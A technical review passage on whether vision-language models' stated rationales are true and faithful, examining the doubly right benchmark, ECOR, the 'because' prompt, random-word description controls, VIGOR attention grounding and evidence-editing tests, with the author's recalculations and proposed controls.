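A model could earn a high RR without detecting the named feature. It could recognise the category and then always give the same five rationales from GPT-3's list for it. CIFAR-10+ has 63 rationales for 10 categories, and five per category cover 50 of them. The annotated rationale would therefore be among the five for 50/63 = 79.4% of the correctly labelled photographs, almost the same as the trained model's rationale share of 79.5%.

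Mao and colleagues did not make this comparison, which assumes that every list has at least five entries, that the photographs are spread evenly over the rationales, and that no two categories share a phrase. With seven entries per list, the average that Rasekh and colleagues give, the figure falls to 71%, eight points below the trained model's share. The test set is small, so that share has a margin of error of about four points either way. The near-exact match could be a coincidence, but it means that a score of 70.82% on CIFAR-10+ is not evidence that the model detected the webbed feet.

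On the other five datasets, the trained model does much worse than the imaginary one. The lists in these datasets average between four and six rationales, so five picks from the right list would include the annotated rationale at least 86% of the time. The trained model's picks include it between 14% and 45% of the time. The model has not fully learned which rationales belong to which category, let alone which ones a given photograph shows.

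The relabelled data of 2025 include several true rationales per image, which allows a similar check. Rasekh and colleagues list 56 rationales for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, an average of 5.6 per category, and about 3.5 are true of each photograph. A model that picked that many at random from the correct category's list would find about 62% of the true ones. A model that could detect which features were present should do better than that, but their version of the why prompt found 38% when its label was right.

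One of the original examples also seems to reflect knowledge of the category. For a photograph of a kimono, the trained model's top three rationales include "often worn by women on special occasions", which is true of kimonos but can't be seen in a single photograph.

The transfer results are evidence against simple memorisation, because a prompt trained on CIFAR-100+ was not trained on the lists for CIFAR-10+. They don't show whether the model detects the feature in the image. CLIP's text encoder was trained on millions of captions and may already associate "frog" with "webbed feet". If the prompt strengthened such associations, the model would choose more fitting rationales for new objects too, whether or not the features were visible.

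Mao and colleagues also present heatmaps in which the why prompt shifts CLIP's attention to the region that the rationale names. If this happened reliably, it would be good evidence that the model uses the named feature. But they show only selected images and report no score for the heatmaps, which they had themselves criticized as impossible to evaluate.

A more direct test could use the existing photographs, randomly swapping the annotated rationales among the correctly labelled frogs and scoring the same answers again. If the share of rationales scored as correct hardly changed, the model would be giving features that frogs usually have. A sharp fall would mean that its choice of rationale depends on the individual photograph.

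## What later work shows about whether the stated reason is the real one

Swapping rationales between photographs would show whether a model picks features it can see, but not whether those features led it to its label. Suppose a photograph shows a frog with webbed feet on a lily pad, and a model that has learned to associate lily pads with frogs answers "frog" and "webbed feet". The rationale is true of the image but not faithful, because the model relied on the lily pad. Researchers who study language models call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to images.

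The doubly right benchmark checks only whether the rationale is true, and it can penalise a faithful one. If the husky classifier had given "snow on the ground" as its reason for answering "wolf", that reason would have been faithful, but a benchmark that accepts only features of the animal would have marked it wrong. A higher RR may therefore mean that a model relies on better features, or only that it names better ones.

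### Putting the rationale first

One early response was to change how the model scores the label and the reason. In *ECOR* (2024), Rasekh and colleagues define an explainable model as one that gives a high joint probability to the true category c and the true rationale r of an image I. They consider three ways to compute it:

- independently: P(c | I) · P(r | I)
- category first: P(c | I) · P(r | c, I)
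- rationale first: P(r | I) · P(c | r, I)

ECOR predicts the rationale first and then the category, because a reason should help to identify the object, and not the other way round. If the two were predicted independently, the category would not depend on the rationale. ECOR scores the rationale with the sentence "There is [rationale] in the photo" and the category with the "because" sentence from Mao and colleagues. Training adds the same kind of vectors as the why prompt, but uses a separate loss for each sentence. The model then keeps the five pairs of category and rationale whose two scores have the highest product.

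The table gives the RR for the why prompt and for each of the three versions.

| Dataset | Why prompt | Rationale first (ECOR) | Category first | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 70.82 | 65.69 | 67.40 | 68.86 |
| CIFAR-100+ | 22.27 | 29.49 | 22.59 | 35.39 |
| Food101+ | 25.25 | 30.25 | 27.80 | 36.81 |
| Caltech101+ | 23.64 | 27.24 | 26.06 | 34.21 |
| SUN+ | 6.70 | 17.01 | 7.17 | 14.52 |
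| ImageNet+ | 3.63 | 8.87 | 4.42 | 1.17 |

Two of the Caltech101+ figures are doubtful. ECOR's score is 27.24 in one published table and 23.61 in another, and the category-first row repeats a row for Food101+.

ECOR beats the why prompt on every dataset except CIFAR-10+. It also recovers many of the labels that the why prompt lost, raising category accuracy from 15% to 40% on SUN+ and from 25% to 39% on ImageNet+. Higher category accuracy accounts for the whole gain on SUN+, where the rationale share falls from 45% to 42%. On ImageNet+ the rationale share also rises, from 14% to 23%.

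The last column is a problem for the argument behind ECOR. The independent version ignores the rationale when it scores the category, yet it beats ECOR by 3 to 7 points on the four smaller datasets. Rasekh and colleagues acknowledge this and call that version unexplainable because it ignores the rationale. But if a method can get the higher RR without using the rationale to choose the label, RR does not measure whether the rationale influenced the label.

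Nor does the order of the factors settle what caused what. By the rules of probability, the category-first and rationale-first products are equal:

P(r | I) · P(c | r, I) = P(c | I) · P(r | c, I) = P(c, r | I).

The probability of rain and a wet street together can likewise be calculated by starting with either one, although only the rain causes the wetness. ECOR's two versions get different scores because CLIP only approximates each factor, and the versions use different sentences and training. The factor P(c | r, I) still depends on the image, so a model can recognise the frog from the lily pad and give "frog" a high probability whatever the rationale.

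### Whether CLIP understands "because"

ECOR and the why prompt both assume that "a frog because there is webbed feet" makes CLIP judge the category in the light of the rationale. In their 2025 paper, Rasekh and colleagues set out to test this. For an image x with true category c and true rationale r, they divided the category-first product by the rationale-first product. Both products equal P(c, r | x), so the ratio should be 1. The researchers took P(c | x) and P(r | x) from ordinary CLIP scoring and the two conditional probabilities from the "because" sentence. The result depends on the sharpness of the softmax. At the lowest setting, which they consider more valid than the high ones, the ratio was 5.7 for CIFAR-10, 4.8 for CIFAR-100, 4.5 for Food-101 and 4.3 for SUN. They conclude that "because" does not act as a condition.

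These numbers probably have another cause. At the lowest setting, all candidates get nearly equal probabilities. With 10 categories and 56 rationales, as in *ECOR*'s version of CIFAR-10, P(c | x) is about 1/10 and P(r | x) about 1/56. *ECOR* describes a single softmax over every pairing of category and rationale, which here means 560 sentences. If both conditional probabilities come from that softmax, they are the same number and cancel, which leaves 56/10 = 5.6. The same calculation gives 4.7, 4.4 and 4.3 for the other three datasets, almost exactly the published ratios. A proper conditional probability would be computed over only the sentences that share the given rationale or category. The ratio would then be close to 1 at this setting, even if the word "because" had no effect on CLIP's output.

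*ECOR* offers better evidence. Rasekh and colleagues reversed the sentence to "There is [rationale] because this is a photo of a [category]" and retrained the model. If CLIP grasped the direction of the explanation, this should have lowered RR a lot. RR fell by about 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10+, CIFAR-100+, Food101+ and SUN+, but from 8.87% to 2.65% on ImageNet+. The wording clearly matters on ImageNet+, but the experiment doesn't show whether the drop comes from the meaning of "because", the word order or the prominence of the category name.

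### Several rationales, and a label that depends on them

The 2025 paper also addressed the benchmark's limit of one rationale per image. Rasekh and colleagues searched each image for all of its category's rationales, using an object detector that can look for any phrase. Under human supervision, they kept the rationales it found with a confidence above 0.1. The new score gives partial credit. If an image has four true rationales and a model names the right category and finds two of them, the image counts as 0.5 towards RR and 0.5 towards RW. This is fairer to a model that picks a visible feature the original benchmark didn't label, but the accepted rationales now depend on what the detector can find, and the confidence threshold is low.

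Their own method needs no training and drops the "because" sentence. It adds the embedding of the image to the embeddings of the chosen rationales and selects the category whose embedding lies closest to the sum:

score(c) = c · (x + r₁ + … + rₘ) / ‖x + r₁ + … + rₘ‖.

The method also projects the category's embedding onto the space that the image and rationales span, but this leaves the score unchanged because the sum already lies in that space. It chooses rationales one at a time, each time adding the phrase that gives the highest joint probability with a category.

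Here, changing a rationale changes the label's score. With three rationales, only one of the four vectors in the sum comes from the image. The stated reasons therefore help determine the label, as in the 2022 workshop model by Teotia, Mao and Vondrick, though the categories also affect which reasons the method picks.

On ImageNet, the method reached an RR of 8.35%, compared with 2.92% for the why prompt, which was trained on the older single-rationale data. But its category accuracy was only 29%, compared with 60% for the why prompt. Its accuracy was also 12 to 29 points lower on four of the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, both methods labelled almost every image correctly. One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that a few short phrases identify an object less well than its picture does. "Four legs" and "a long tail" fit hundreds of ImageNet categories, and in this method they can outweigh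 the image. Fine-tuning raised RR on ImageNet to 12.61% and category accuracy to 41%, still well below the why prompt's 60%.

### Random words in place of reasons

A simple way to test whether a model uses a description is to replace it with nonsense. Menon and Vondrick's method averages over GPT-3's descriptions, and its gains in accuracy had seemed to show that CLIP was using the described features. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced those descriptions with nonsense.

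They first gave every category in a dataset the same randomly chosen set of GPT-3's descriptions, so the descriptions could no longer help tell the categories apart. Over eight datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 57.34% without descriptions, 58.56% with the right ones and 58.16% with the shared random set. They then replaced the descriptions with random words or characters, as in "waffle, which has foot loud" or "waffle, which has jmhj". Accuracy was 58.57%, almost the same as with the right descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, accuracy was 0.2 and 0.6 points lower with nonsense than with GPT-3's descriptions.

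Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Each phrase shifts the embedding of "waffle" a little, and the average over many phrases represents the category more reliably than any single phrase does. A further test supports this, because accuracy dropped when each category was scored by its best-matching description instead of the average. If CLIP recognised the features, that method should have worked at least as well as averaging.

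The descriptions still help slightly, however. When Roth and colleagues combined them with random words and a general term such as "food" or "bird", average accuracy reached 60.21%, compared with 59.47% without the descriptions. They do not credit this gain entirely to the descriptions' meaning, and suggest that the GPT-3 text acts partly as another, more structured kind of noise.

This result predates most work on rationales for CLIP, and it concerns averaged scores, not the why prompt. It still undermines the common inference that a model which gets more accurate when given true features must be using them. One could apply the same control to the why prompt by replacing "webbed feet" with random words in all the candidate sentences and counting how many labels change.

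### Where the model looks

If a model gives webbed feet as its reason, one can also check whether it used the part of the image that shows them. Li, Ma and Peng (2024) did this by requiring each rationale to match the image region that shows it. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) apply the idea to multimodal large language models, which take in images and write free text. They call the requirement "double correctness", meaning that the output must be right and must rest on the right part of the image.

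VIGOR contains 1,000 images and 31,433 masks, each marking the pixels that show one concept. The 3,011 concepts include colours, textures, objects, parts, actions and spatial relations. More than half of the masks come from existing datasets. Automatic tools proposed the others, and three multimodal models voted on which to keep. When people checked a sample of 500 results, 83% of their ratings were favourable.

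For each image, GPT-5.4 wrote a caption that mentions all the annotated concepts. Chen and colleagues gave each model the image and caption and recorded the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on each part of the image. They compared the attention for a word such as "belt" with the mask for the belt, using two measures. Pointing accuracy is how often the pixel with the most attention falls inside the mask. Average precision uses the whole attention map and is high when pixels inside the mask get more attention than those outside it.

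They tested 26 open-weight models with 1 to 38 billion parameters. The best average precision was 31.2 and the best pointing accuracy was 38.7%, compared with about 6 for random maps on both measures. Even in the model with the best pointing accuracy, the peak of attention usually missed the named thing. Larger models did only slightly better within some families. For example, InternVL3.5 scored 28.8 in average precision with 2 billion parameters and 30.0 with 38 billion. Results were worst for textures, materials and shapes, where no model exceeded 19.3. Many rationales in the doubly right benchmark describe these properties, such as a frog's smooth skin.

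Training a model to give located answers did not help much either. Three such methods each raised average precision by 0.2 points. The models may have learned to produce better-looking evidence while their internal processing stayed much the same.

Chen and colleagues also had eight models write their own captions and found that caption quality barely predicted grounding, with a correlation of 0.18. Eight models are too few to be sure, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Across 16 models, those with better grounding tended to invent fewer details on other tests, with a correlation of 0.70.

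The main limitation is that attention is only a proxy for the evidence a model uses. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a model can attend to a region without using it, or use information that the attention map does not show. They chose attention because it agreed with the masks better than the alternatives. With Grad-CAM, a method that traces which regions most affect an output, the best average precision was 19.9, and a different model came first. Some of the masks also came from other models' attention maps, which may favour attention as a measure. Closed models were not included, so the scores don't cover the strongest systems.

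The main test is also limited by its fixed captions. GPT-5.4 chose the words, so the test shows where a model looks when it processes a given word, not why it would have given an answer of its own. Even a model with perfect grounding could look at the feet when it processes "webbed feet" and still have recognised the frog by the lily pad.

### Changing the evidence

The most direct test is to alter the feature a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Lee and colleagues did this for a different task, in which models judged whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Models often called an image persuasive merely because it showed something relevant, such as a coffee machine.

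The researchers trained four open-weight models on rationales that larger models wrote after being told the correct answer. They then tested the trained models' own rationales for three properties. AI judges assessed whether the image supported the rationale's claims (grounding) and whether the rationale supported the model's decision (consistency). To test sensitivity, the researchers used an image editor to weaken the cited evidence and recorded whether the model became less confident in its original answer.

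They also sorted the results into four outcomes like those of the doubly right benchmark, counting a rationale as valid if it was both grounded and consistent. The table shows the average percentage for each outcome across the four models.

| | Answer right, rationale valid | Answer right, rationale not valid | Answer wrong, rationale valid | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.9 | 23.4 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
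| After training | 58.9 | 15.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 |

The share of doubly right results rose by 26 points. But after training, 79% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones came with a valid rationale. A valid rationale therefore gave a user almost no indication of whether the answer was right.

Training raised groundedness from 61.5% to 79.3%, while sensitivity fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. Lee and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which the rationales mention more things that are in the image, including some that matter little to the decision.

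Their control experiment weakens that reading. Visible edits unrelated to the rationale lowered the models' confidence in 54% of cases before training and 47% after, so the trained models reacted less to edits of any kind. Relative to this control, the average effect of editing the cited evidence fell only from 21 points to 19. The effect shrank in three models and grew considerably in the fourth, Gemma.

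Sensitivity comes closer to measuring faithfulness than RR does, because it depends on how the answer changes when the evidence changes. It is still imperfect, since people judged that only 75% of the edits shifted the image's persuasiveness as intended, and an edit can also change other parts of the picture. Lee and colleagues accept that their measures cannot establish that a model relied on its stated reason. Object recognition would be an easier setting for the test than persuasion, because a frog without webbed feet is still a frog. Any loss of confidence in "frog" after removing the webbing can be compared with the loss after removing the lily pad.
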